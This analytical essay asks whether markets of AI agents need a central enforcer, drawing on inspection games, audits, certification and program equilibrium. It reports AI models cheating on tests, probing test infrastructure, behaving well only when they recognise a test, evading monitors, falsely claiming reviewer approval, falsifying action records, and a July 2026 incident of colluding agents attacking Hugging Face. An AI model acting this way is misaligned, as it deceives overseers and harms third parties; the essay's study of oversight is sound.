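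An *audit* is a check of an agent's conduct by someone other than the agent and its partner. For example, an auditor could redo a sample of contract checks or compare the database's log with the agreed limit on queries. The result can lead to a penalty, which may deter strategic agents, or it can inform possible partners. Deterring agents depends much more on enforcement than informing partners does.

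### How often an auditor has to check

An auditor that can't check every dealing has to choose which ones to check, and a strategic agent has to guess whether its next dealing will be checked. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys its later use in accounting and environmental surveillance. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector wants to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as reliably and early as possible.

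Suppose a strategic agent gains 10 by cheating in a dealing. If the auditor checks that dealing, it has a 90% chance of detecting the cheating, in which case the agent receives a penalty of 100. The auditor loses 1 for each check and gains 20 for each instance of cheating it detects.

If the auditor never checks, the agent always cheats. If the agent always cheats, the auditor does best by checking every dealing. The agent then stops cheating, and the auditor no longer has a reason to pay for checks. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both randomise. Cheating doesn't pay if

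audit probability × detection rate × penalty ≥ gain from cheating.

With these numbers, the auditor has to check at least 10/(0.9 × 100), or about 11%, of dealings.

In equilibrium the agent still cheats in about 5.6% of dealings, because at that rate the auditor's expected reward just covers the cost of a check. If the penalty rises to 1,000, the auditor checks only 1.1% of dealings, but the agent cheats as often as before. At the original penalty, the auditor can do better by announcing a checking rate slightly above 11% and keeping to it, because a strategic agent then never cheats. The auditor then catches almost no cheating, however, so someone has to pay it for checking instead of for catching cheats.

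The table shows how the required rate depends on the penalty when the gain is 10 and the detection rate is 90%.

| Penalty | Share of dealings the auditor must check |
|---|---|
| 5 | No rate is enough |
| 12 | 93% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |

With a penalty of 5, an agent that cheats gains 10 and loses only 4.5 on average, even if the auditor checks every dealing. If the auditor could also reverse the deal and take back the 10, checking 74% of dealings would be enough to deter cheating.

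An audit therefore deters cheating only if getting caught leads to a penalty. Loss of reputation can't serve as a penalty of 100 if the agent can buy a new identity for 5. A deposit can, but someone has to hold it and surrender it when the auditor finds cheating. Each open transaction needs its own deposit, or an owner could cheat through many copies of an agent at once and forfeit only one deposit.

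Defectors cheat whatever the penalty, so they stop only if the market excludes them once they are caught. An auditor that checks 11% of dealings and detects 90% of the cheating in them has about a one in ten chance of catching a defector in any given dealing. On average, a defector has cheated ten partners by the time the auditor first catches it.

Threatened penalties seem to influence current models, but they don't stop all cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so an auditor who checked only web searches would miss it. The strictest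 instructions both clarified the rules and added a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from the threat.

### When most of the flagged agents are honest

Suppose a market has 100 defectors and 9,900 honest agents, and an auditor examines each agent once. It flags 90% of the defectors and mistakenly flags 2% of the honest agents, which comes to 90 defectors and 198 honest agents. If every flagged agent forfeited the same deposit, honest agents would pay more than two thirds of the total.

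A second audit of the 288 flagged agents clears most of the honest ones if its errors are independent of the first audit's. It flags 81 of the 90 defectors again, but only about 4 of the 198 honest agents. However, the number of defectors that escape detection rises from 10 to 19.

Mistaken flags also weaken deterrence slightly, because an agent that behaves well may still be fined. In the inspection game above, a 2% rate of mistaken flags raises the required audit rate from 11.1% to 11.4%. An honest agent then pays about 0.23 in undeserved fines per dealing.

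Some apparent cheating comes from an unclear rule. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games without mentioning it in its final output. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5 games. An auditor could reasonably object to the missing disclosure in the first 20 games. But a model trained to use tools might honestly have understood its ability to include them, and an auditor working from the original wording would have flagged all 20.

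### Auditors that make the same mistakes

A second audit adds almost nothing if both auditors are copies of one model. If an honest agent has an unusual but legitimate way of working that misleads the first copy, it will probably mislead the second. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same error. If each makes it with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both make it with probability

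*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The study tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these values to the two audits of the market, treating a copy as making exactly the same errors as the original.

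| Second auditor | Defectors flagged twice | Honest agents flagged twice | Defectors among agents flagged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Different model family | 83 | 54 | 61% |
| Same model family | 84 | 74 | 53% |
| Copy of the first auditor | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The correlations come from judging factual claims, so they may differ for audits of conduct. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families made little difference. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. Those models made many errors, so even independent models would often have made the same ones. But in the market example each auditor errs only 2% of the time, and correlation accounts for more than 90% of the auditors' shared errors.

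Using better models as auditors may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Adding more auditors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

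The audited agents may be copies too. If the market consists of 100 copies each of 100 models, an auditor that misreads one copy's habits may also misread them in every other copy of that model. The 198 mistaken flags could then fall on nearly all the copies of two models. But catching one copy cheating also gives the auditor a reason to examine the other copies of that model.

A second audit is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as testing the delivered software instead of rereading the agent's log. Auditors can also plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes coding tasks with built-in cheats that a program can recognise. This method needs no human or AI judge, but it detects only the cheats that the auditor planted.

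### Audits that only inform partners

An auditor with no power to punish can publish its results and let other agents decide how to respond. After one audit of the whole market, 9,712 agents have passed, and only 10 of them (about 0.1%) are defectors. In the earlier model of single dealings, honest agents facing 1% defectors would cooperate as long as a hostile partner could make them lose no more than 98 units. If they deal only with agents that have passed, that limit rises to about 969 units.

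Even without fines, such an audit weakens Hobbes's second premise, that honest agents can't tell who the defectors are. If flagged agents lose business throughout the market, the audit is also a shared enforcement mechanism that works by exclusion. When a buyer hires its own auditor and keeps the results to itself, the audit protects only that buyer.

Informing partners of audit results works best against defectors whose past conduct predicts their future conduct. A strategic agent can behave well until it passes the audit and then cheat. An audit used only to inform partners also leaves the shared database unprotected, as a blacklist does.

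Publishing the details of a cheat may teach other agents to use it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents working in teams on tasks with automated checks. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat if it was labeled "accepted", and most copied it even if it was labeled "rejected". After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing who cheated but not how.

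### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can have reasons to lie. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting industrial plants to submit yearly audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than a proper audit cost at most plants, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

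The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

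Under the old system, only 7% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, compared with 59% of independent readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from selecting more honest auditors.

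Under the old system, the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards did little while a reputation for leniency still attracted customers.

More truthful audits also reduced pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator ordered closure warnings or utility disconnections in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. This fits the deterrence condition, because better detection changed behaviour where the expected penalty was large.

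The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, the auditors could pass a higher fee back to the plant.

Sellers in the market of 10,000 agents would have the same reason to choose lenient auditors. Using AI auditors wouldn't solve this, because sellers could look for a lenient model. The Gujarat solution needs a body that assigns, pays and rechecks auditors. That makes detection more centralised, even if other agents decide what to do about a seller that fails an audit.

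From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier (the most advanced) AI models to have an independent audit every year. The law sets requirements for auditors' competence, screening for conflicts of interest, and publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

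Under the Illinois law, the developer must hire its own auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Audited firms also hired their own auditors under the old system in Gujarat, although the screening and publication rules may make the Illinois audits more reliable. Duflo and colleagues add that large auditors with reputations to protect can have better incentives, but that this has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States. The Illinois audits will cover a developer's internal controls and compliance with the law, but not how individual agents treat their trading partners.

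### How much cheating auditors detect

The calculations above assume that auditors detect 90% of cheating, which may be too optimistic for current AI auditors. Meta's HackBench tests whether models can find the commands AI research agents used to cheat. According to a Chinese news report, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), the benchmark uses 169 logs averaging 264 commands each, and the typical log contains one cheating command.

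The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much of the cheating a model finds with how many of its accusations are correct. Some models flagged many innocent commands, and others missed much of the cheating. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether an agent cheated. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. All the logs contained cheating, so the results don't show how often these models would accuse an innocent agent.

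Audits can also produce very different estimates of cheating. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when the instructions didn't forbid it, while an earlier study of tasks from the same benchmark found it in 3.4%. The two audits covered different runs, so the gap doesn't prove that the earlier one missed most of the cheating. If it did detect only about one case in eleven, a penalty of 100 would not deter an agent that gains 10 from cheating, even if the auditor checked every dealing. NIST warns that its own figures on cheating in agent tests include only what its tool detected, so the models may have cheated more often.

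In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

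Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps them private, so developers can't train models on them. This makes its results more useful to a prospective partner than a seller's own claims. But the rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so an average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the others. The rates also don't show what share of agents are defectors. If every copy of a model had a 0.8% chance of cheating in each task, 55% of copies would cheat at least once in 100 tasks, and a market that permanently banned agents for a single offence would eventually ban most of them.

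### Agents that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figure doesn't show whether this awareness lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate.

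In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no failures here may not be reliable in other settings, and advises reading the result alongside the findings on test awareness.

Recognising a test doesn't by itself show that a model would have cheated otherwise. But if a strategic agent recognised 41% of staged tests and behaved well only in those, the auditor's detection rate would fall from 90% to about 53%. With a gain of 10 from cheating and a penalty of 100 for being caught, the auditor would have to make about 19% of dealings tests, instead of 11%, to deter the agent. If the agent recognised every test, adding more tests would not deter it.

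This strategy works only if the agent can tell tests from real dealings. A strategic agent that suspected any task could be a test would always behave well. Auditors can encourage that suspicion by checking random samples of real work after it is finished, which leaves no staged test to recognise. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions in this way. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so auditors have to get such approvals directly from the reviewer.

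## Verifying in advance that an agent is trustworthy

Audits usually catch a defector only after it has cheated somebody. Hobbes's second premise would fail if agents had *verified trustworthiness*, meaning evidence about an agent's type that partners can see before a deal and that doesn't rest on the agent's own word. In the market of 10,000 agents, the 9,900 honest agents would then cooperate only with one another. They would earn as much as they do with a complete blacklist, but no defector would cheat a first victim.

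Advance verification is the strongest case against an enforcer in trade. If it worked, honest agents would have no reason to guard against cheating, owners would have no reason to deploy cheats, and nobody would need to fine or ban anyone. But like a blacklist, it would leave the shared database unprotected.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar case for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he asks which disposition would serve a person best. In an earlier Tanner Lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*, he had used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that egoism is self-defeating.

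*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) describes the two dispositions that Gauthier compared. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what benefits it most, so it cheats in any single dealing where it gains by cheating. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating them, and defects against the rest.

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, straightforward maximisers never find anyone to exploit and always get the payoff for mutual defection. Constrained maximisers get more whenever they meet one another. Gauthier accepted that people are not that easy to read. He called them *translucent*, which Koons (1994) explains as meaning that others have a reasonably good chance of identifying their type.

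For translucent agents, the comparison depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and is exploited.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Put the payoff for exploiting a partner at 1 and for being exploited at 0, and let *c* and *d* be the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A constrained maximiser then earns *d* + *rp*(*c* − *d*) − (1 − *r*)*qd* on average, and a straightforward maximiser earns *d* + *rq*(1 − *d*). Gauthier's condition for the constrained maximiser to do better is

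*p*/*q* > (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/[*r*(*c* − *d*)].

With his payoffs of 2/3 for mutual cooperation and 1/3 for mutual defection, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. If 99% of the population is honest, *p* has to be at least 2.01 times *q*. The minimum ratio rises to 3 if 50% is honest and 11 if 10% is. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, it is 2.03 for a population that is 99% honest.

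A mostly honest population can manage with quite poor verification. If honest agents recognise each other 90% of the time, they still do better than cheats that fool them in up to 44% of meetings.

But poor verification makes honest agents miss good deals with one another. Suppose *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.4, and 1% of agents are cheats. Honest agents then earn 0.629 on average and cheats 0.597. If the honest agents stopped checking and trusted everyone, they would earn 0.66, because the deals they lose by misjudging one another are worth more than what the cheats can take from them. However, cheats would then earn 0.99, and owners would soon deploy more of them. When cheats are this rare, the checks are worth making mainly because they keep cheating less profitable than honesty.

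Critics objected that Gauthier treats *r* as fixed while everyone is supposedly choosing a disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, concludes that the argument arguably works only for a single newcomer to a population of people who simply follow rules. This is a serious limit on a theory of human morality, but the newcomer case fits AI agents rather well. Developers fix most of an agent's disposition in training, and an owner choosing one agent for a market that already contains 9,900 honest ones is close to Franssen's newcomer. The comparison is weaker if many owners reconsider their choice at once.

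Being easy to read can also be dangerous. Murray, who is broadly sympathetic to Gauthier, discusses a disposition from Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) that cheats anyone who would cooperate unconditionally and cooperates with those who would retaliate. In Murray's tournament of 20 imperfectly readable players, these opportunists scored 54.7, and players that cooperated with all cooperators scored 53.6. When Murray deducted points for reading partners, and deducted twice as many from the opportunists for their more thorough reading, the opportunists fell to 50.9 and the cooperators to 51.7. Murray doesn't insist on the exact deductions. But the danger is real for agents trained never to guard against cheats, since a cheat can use evidence of their honesty to identify them as safe to rob.

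### The cost of looking

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) argues that people might benefit from being unable to hide their intentions. A blush may expose a lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when a deal requires trust. Frank models situations in which people need to commit to actions they will later want to avoid, and derives the tastes that would help them do so. These tastes differ sharply from those economists usually assume.

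*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), a study of agents that see one another's principles, points out that AI agents don't reveal themselves involuntarily, as people do by blushing, but that developers can choose to make the agents' principles readable. Reading them still takes time and computation.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an honest agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have got by defecting too. If a perfectly accurate check reduces the agent's payoff by *k*, checking is worthwhile only when the share of defectors exceeds *k*/3. With 1% defectors, *k* must be below 0.03 per deal, which is less than 1% of what the deal is worth to each side.

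Suppose a check costs 0.3. At first the honest agents don't pay for it, so a defector earns nearly 5 per deal and owners deploy more defectors. Once defectors make up 10% of the population, checking is worth its cost. The market settles there, with honest agents checking about two thirds of their partners and everyone earning 3.6. Most agents remain honest, but verification that each agent buys for itself can't keep defectors at 1%.

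A certificate would save work because one body examines an agent once, and every later partner can read the result with almost no effort. But the whole market then depends on that body's honesty and competence.

### Agents that read each other's code

Mintoff and Murray both point out that constrained maximisers cooperate only if they expect the other party to cooperate, so two of them might wait for each other forever. Murray adds that computers programmed this way couldn't determine what to do. Computer scientists have found several ways around the problem, all of which depend on one program being able to read another's code, an ability that people lack with each other.

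Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read both programs before it chooses. In his *program equilibrium*, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) defines it, replacing either program with a different one would lower that player's expected payoff. The simplest cooperative example is two lines long:

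    If my partner's code is identical to mine, cooperate.
    Otherwise, defect.

If A and B both submit this program, they get 4 each. If B's owner submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 3. The same holds for A, so neither owner gains by switching. The two agents therefore cooperate in a single anonymous interaction, without reputations or an enforcer.

The program requires an exact match, so adding a comment to B's copy makes A defect even though the copy behaves the same. For the same reason, two honest agents from different developers would never cooperate.

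*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaces the matching test with a search for a mathematical proof. The paper's program cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate, and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a partner that defects, and it can cooperate with programs written differently from itself.

It is less obvious that two such programs would cooperate with each other, because each one's choice depends on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out a proof that they would, using a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let *P* be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.

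1. The code makes the program cooperate if it finds a proof of *P*.
2. From the code, one can therefore prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. So a proof of *P* exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The same logic can produce the opposite result. Andrew Critch and co-authors examined a program that sounds friendlier, because it cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Let *P* be the statement that this program defects against its copy. If *P* is provable, the program finds the proof and defects, so *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable, and both copies defect, whereas two copies of the program that requires proof of cooperation would cooperate.

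Critch and co-authors also proposed a program described in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) as "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent".

An agent can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's program. If both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution in which the program cooperates without simulating its partner with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without running another, and each program above it copies that choice.

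With ε at 5%, a chain contains 20 runs on average. An owner who submitted a program that always defects would earn 3.1 against this one, compared with 4 for submitting a copy of it. Larger groups need a different design, because if a program simulates two partners at once, each run starts 1.9 others on average and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Agents that use different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that programs built on different proof-based designs work together, as do combinations of proof and simulation. The honest agents in a market would therefore not all need to run the same program.

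Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a more realistic case, in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Both players can gain from this if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In some other games, simulation leaves both worse off. Even in the favourable case, a buyer won't pay to simulate a seller it already expects to be honest, so the cost problem described above applies here too.

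These results show that cooperation between strangers doesn't logically require a common power, but they are hard to apply to current AI agents. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, its owner's instructions and whatever text it reads during the task, and nobody knows how to prove that such a system will deliver honest work. To simulate a partner, an agent would need access to the partner's model and private instructions, which most owners would refuse to hand over. A partner that recognised the simulation could also behave well during it and cheat afterwards, as in the audits discussed earlier.

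### What partners can check about an AI agent

A seller might tell a buyer that its agent runs a particular model, that the developer trained this model to be honest, that it passed certain tests, and that the agent will do the work properly. Each claim needs different evidence.

The model's identity is the easiest to establish in principle. A program can compute a short fingerprint of the model's files and compare it with one the developer has published. The fingerprint doesn't cover the owner's instructions, so an owner could tell a certified model to cheat. The fingerprint also has to come from a part of the system that the agent can't alter.

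An incident in July 2026 shows why that matters. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, with false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The false entries that the investigators noticed were small trials, but they couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

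Training is harder to check, because developers keep most of the details secret. The investigators had unusually good access, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Even full knowledge of the training might not have been enough. OpenAI had trained the models itself, and has since disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

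Test results are much easier to obtain, but their value is disputed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

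This suggests that a selling agent's honesty may depend on how difficult the job is. The agent may reliably report its results when checking a simple contract but invent them when the contract is beyond its abilities. A useful certificate would have to state which tasks it covers.

No current method can verify in advance what an agent will do in its next deal. The closest substitute is to monitor the agent's reasoning as it works. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which makes such monitoring likely to work. Monitoring systems already in use caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied, and agents could disable or fool some of them. An agent's owner or developer can monitor it this way, but a stranger about to buy from it usually can't.

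Current AI agents are therefore translucent at best. That could be enough in a mostly honest market, since Gauthier's condition requires only that honest agents recognise each other (*p*) about twice as often as cheats deceive them (*q*). But if a certificate describes only the model, an owner who gives that model dishonest instructions can show the same certificate as an honest owner, and *q* may be nearly as high as *p*.

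### Agents that change after the check

A certificate describes an agent as it was when it was examined. The owner can change the agent's instructions an hour later, or the developer can update the model. The July incident suggests a less obvious possibility, that the model's circumstances can change while the model stays the same.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board that others could find. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They worked together to deceive the program they believed would score their work. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, which about 700 agents joined.

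According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. That inclination would look like a virtue in a test of cooperation. Testing each agent alone, on tasks it could solve, might have revealed nothing wrong.

Nobody had certified these agents as trustworthy, so the case is an imperfect example of change after verification. Their use of message boards during training also suggests that the disposition existed before July and that a better examination might have found it. But the agents went from a first message to an attack in less than three days, so a certificate renewed monthly would probably have stayed valid throughout.

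Checking more often reduces the share of certified agents that are defectors. Suppose each honest agent has a 0.1% chance per day of turning into a defector, and every check detects those that have turned. If certificates last 30 days, about 1.5% of certified agents are defectors at any time. If they last one day, the figure is 0.05%. In the earlier model of single dealings, honest agents facing 1.5% defectors keep cooperating only if they would lose no more than about 65 units to a betrayal. At 0.05%, that limit rises to nearly 2,000 units.

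Frequent checks help only if they test the agent under conditions like those in which it works. Examining each of OpenAI's agents alone every morning might have missed the problem every time. The examiner would also have to test agents in groups, under pressure and on tasks they can't complete, or else observe them at work. Just before a short deal, a partner could check the agent's model and instructions, which would leave the owner little time to change them. During a task that lasts several days, though, the agent has plenty of time to meet new circumstances after passing the check.

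### Copies that fail together

Suppose a developer's tests give 99% confidence that a model is honest. If the 10,000 agents in a market ran unrelated models, each with its own 1% chance of being a defector, the market would almost certainly contain about 100 defectors. If the agents are all copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none are defectors and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. The expected number of defectors is the same in both cases, but if the copied model is dishonest, there are no honest agents left to refuse to deal with the defectors.

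The July agents behaved more like copies than like independent individuals. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Refusals seem to have been rare. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on LessWrong, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

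That 90% is not a failure rate for the model as a whole, because most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board, and those that did had often received an impossible task. The agents also influenced one another, so the figure reflects both their similar dispositions and persuasion among them. Both would matter in a market, because copies that share a weakness can also pass on the idea of exploiting it.

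Using a variety of models would limit the damage. If the market contains 100 copies each of 100 models, and each model independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, there is a 63% chance that at least one model is dishonest and almost no chance that more than ten are. Variety replaces a small risk that every agent is dishonest with a large risk that a hundred or so are, and the remaining agents can exclude those.

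The calculation assumes that different models fail independently. Two models took part in the July attack, both from the same developer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports that an unreleased internal model was the main participant and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That figure doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was less inclined to join, since there may have been fewer copies of it on the board. To get independent failures, a market would need models from several developers, and the shared errors described in the section on audits suggest that even those would not be fully independent.

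### Who verifies the verifier

A buyer that relies on a certificate trusts the issuer instead of the seller. METR's investigation gives a good idea of what a verifier needs from the company it examines.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, could remove any non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators spent six days on its premises but couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Because of the volume of material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search for falsified records, and the search missed at least one known case.

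METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It disclosed this and stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

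One reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

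Using several verifiers reduces the need to trust any one of them. The table assumes that verifiers have the same error rates as the auditors described earlier (10% for defectors and 2% for honest agents) and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for admission | Defectors admitted | Honest agents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier approves | 10 | 198 |
| Two of three approve | 3 | 12 |
| All three approve | 0.1 | 582 |

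Requiring two approvals out of three improves on a single verifier in both respects, and a defector would have to bribe two verifiers instead of one. The benefit shrinks if all three use the same AI model or depend on the same developer for access. If sellers can choose their verifiers, they will look for lenient ones, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did.

Someone therefore has to decide which verifiers to accept. If buyers each decide for themselves and pay for their own checks, verification remains a private safeguard, and Hobbes's fifth premise is false for the deals they check. These will mostly be deals where a check costs very little compared with what the buyer could lose. If the whole market admits only agents with an approved certificate, it already has a shared enforcement mechanism, one that excludes agents before they have done anything wrong.

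## What honest agents still need when all are known to be honest

Suppose verification works perfectly and costs nothing. Honest agents have replaced the 100 defectors in the market, and all 10,000 agents know the others are honest. Hobbes's first two premises are then false, and nobody has to guard against cheats. But the agents still work for different owners. When a deal goes wrong, two agents that serve their owners faithfully will each press their own owner's case.

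### Kavka's morally perfect people

James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argued that this is wrong. The people in the argument have perfect motives but ordinary minds, so they can see the same case differently. The argument has five steps:

1. Morally perfect people can honestly disagree about the facts, about what is right, and about who should bear a cost.
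2. Some of these disagreements need settling, because the two sides can't both act on their own view.
3. Discussion and compromise won't settle them all, since a person can sincerely rank some other value above reaching agreement.
4. People who refuse to compromise get their way against those who are willing to. Others copy what works, so refusal spreads and disputes go unresolved.
5. A government can end the disputes by imposing a settlement and assuring each side that the other will keep to it.

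Kavka allows for another stable outcome, in which most people are "avengers" who stop compromising with anyone who has refused to compromise with them. Like a blacklist, this requires people to recognise one another.

*Why not anarchism?* (2022) objects that people who insist on getting their way are not morally perfect. It adds that a state might make matters worse, because the same people would fight to control it. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* points out that the argument has to establish both that good people may fight over their disagreements and that a state, rather than some milder measure, is the best way to stop them.

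The complaint about moral perfection matters less for AI agents. An honest agent doesn't cheat for gain, but it can be as stubborn as its owner likes. For example, an owner can tell it never to give way on a disputed bill without asking it to lie, and other owners will copy that instruction if it makes money. The worry about control still applies, because owners who won't compromise would also want to choose the market's judges.

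### One contract, two honest readings

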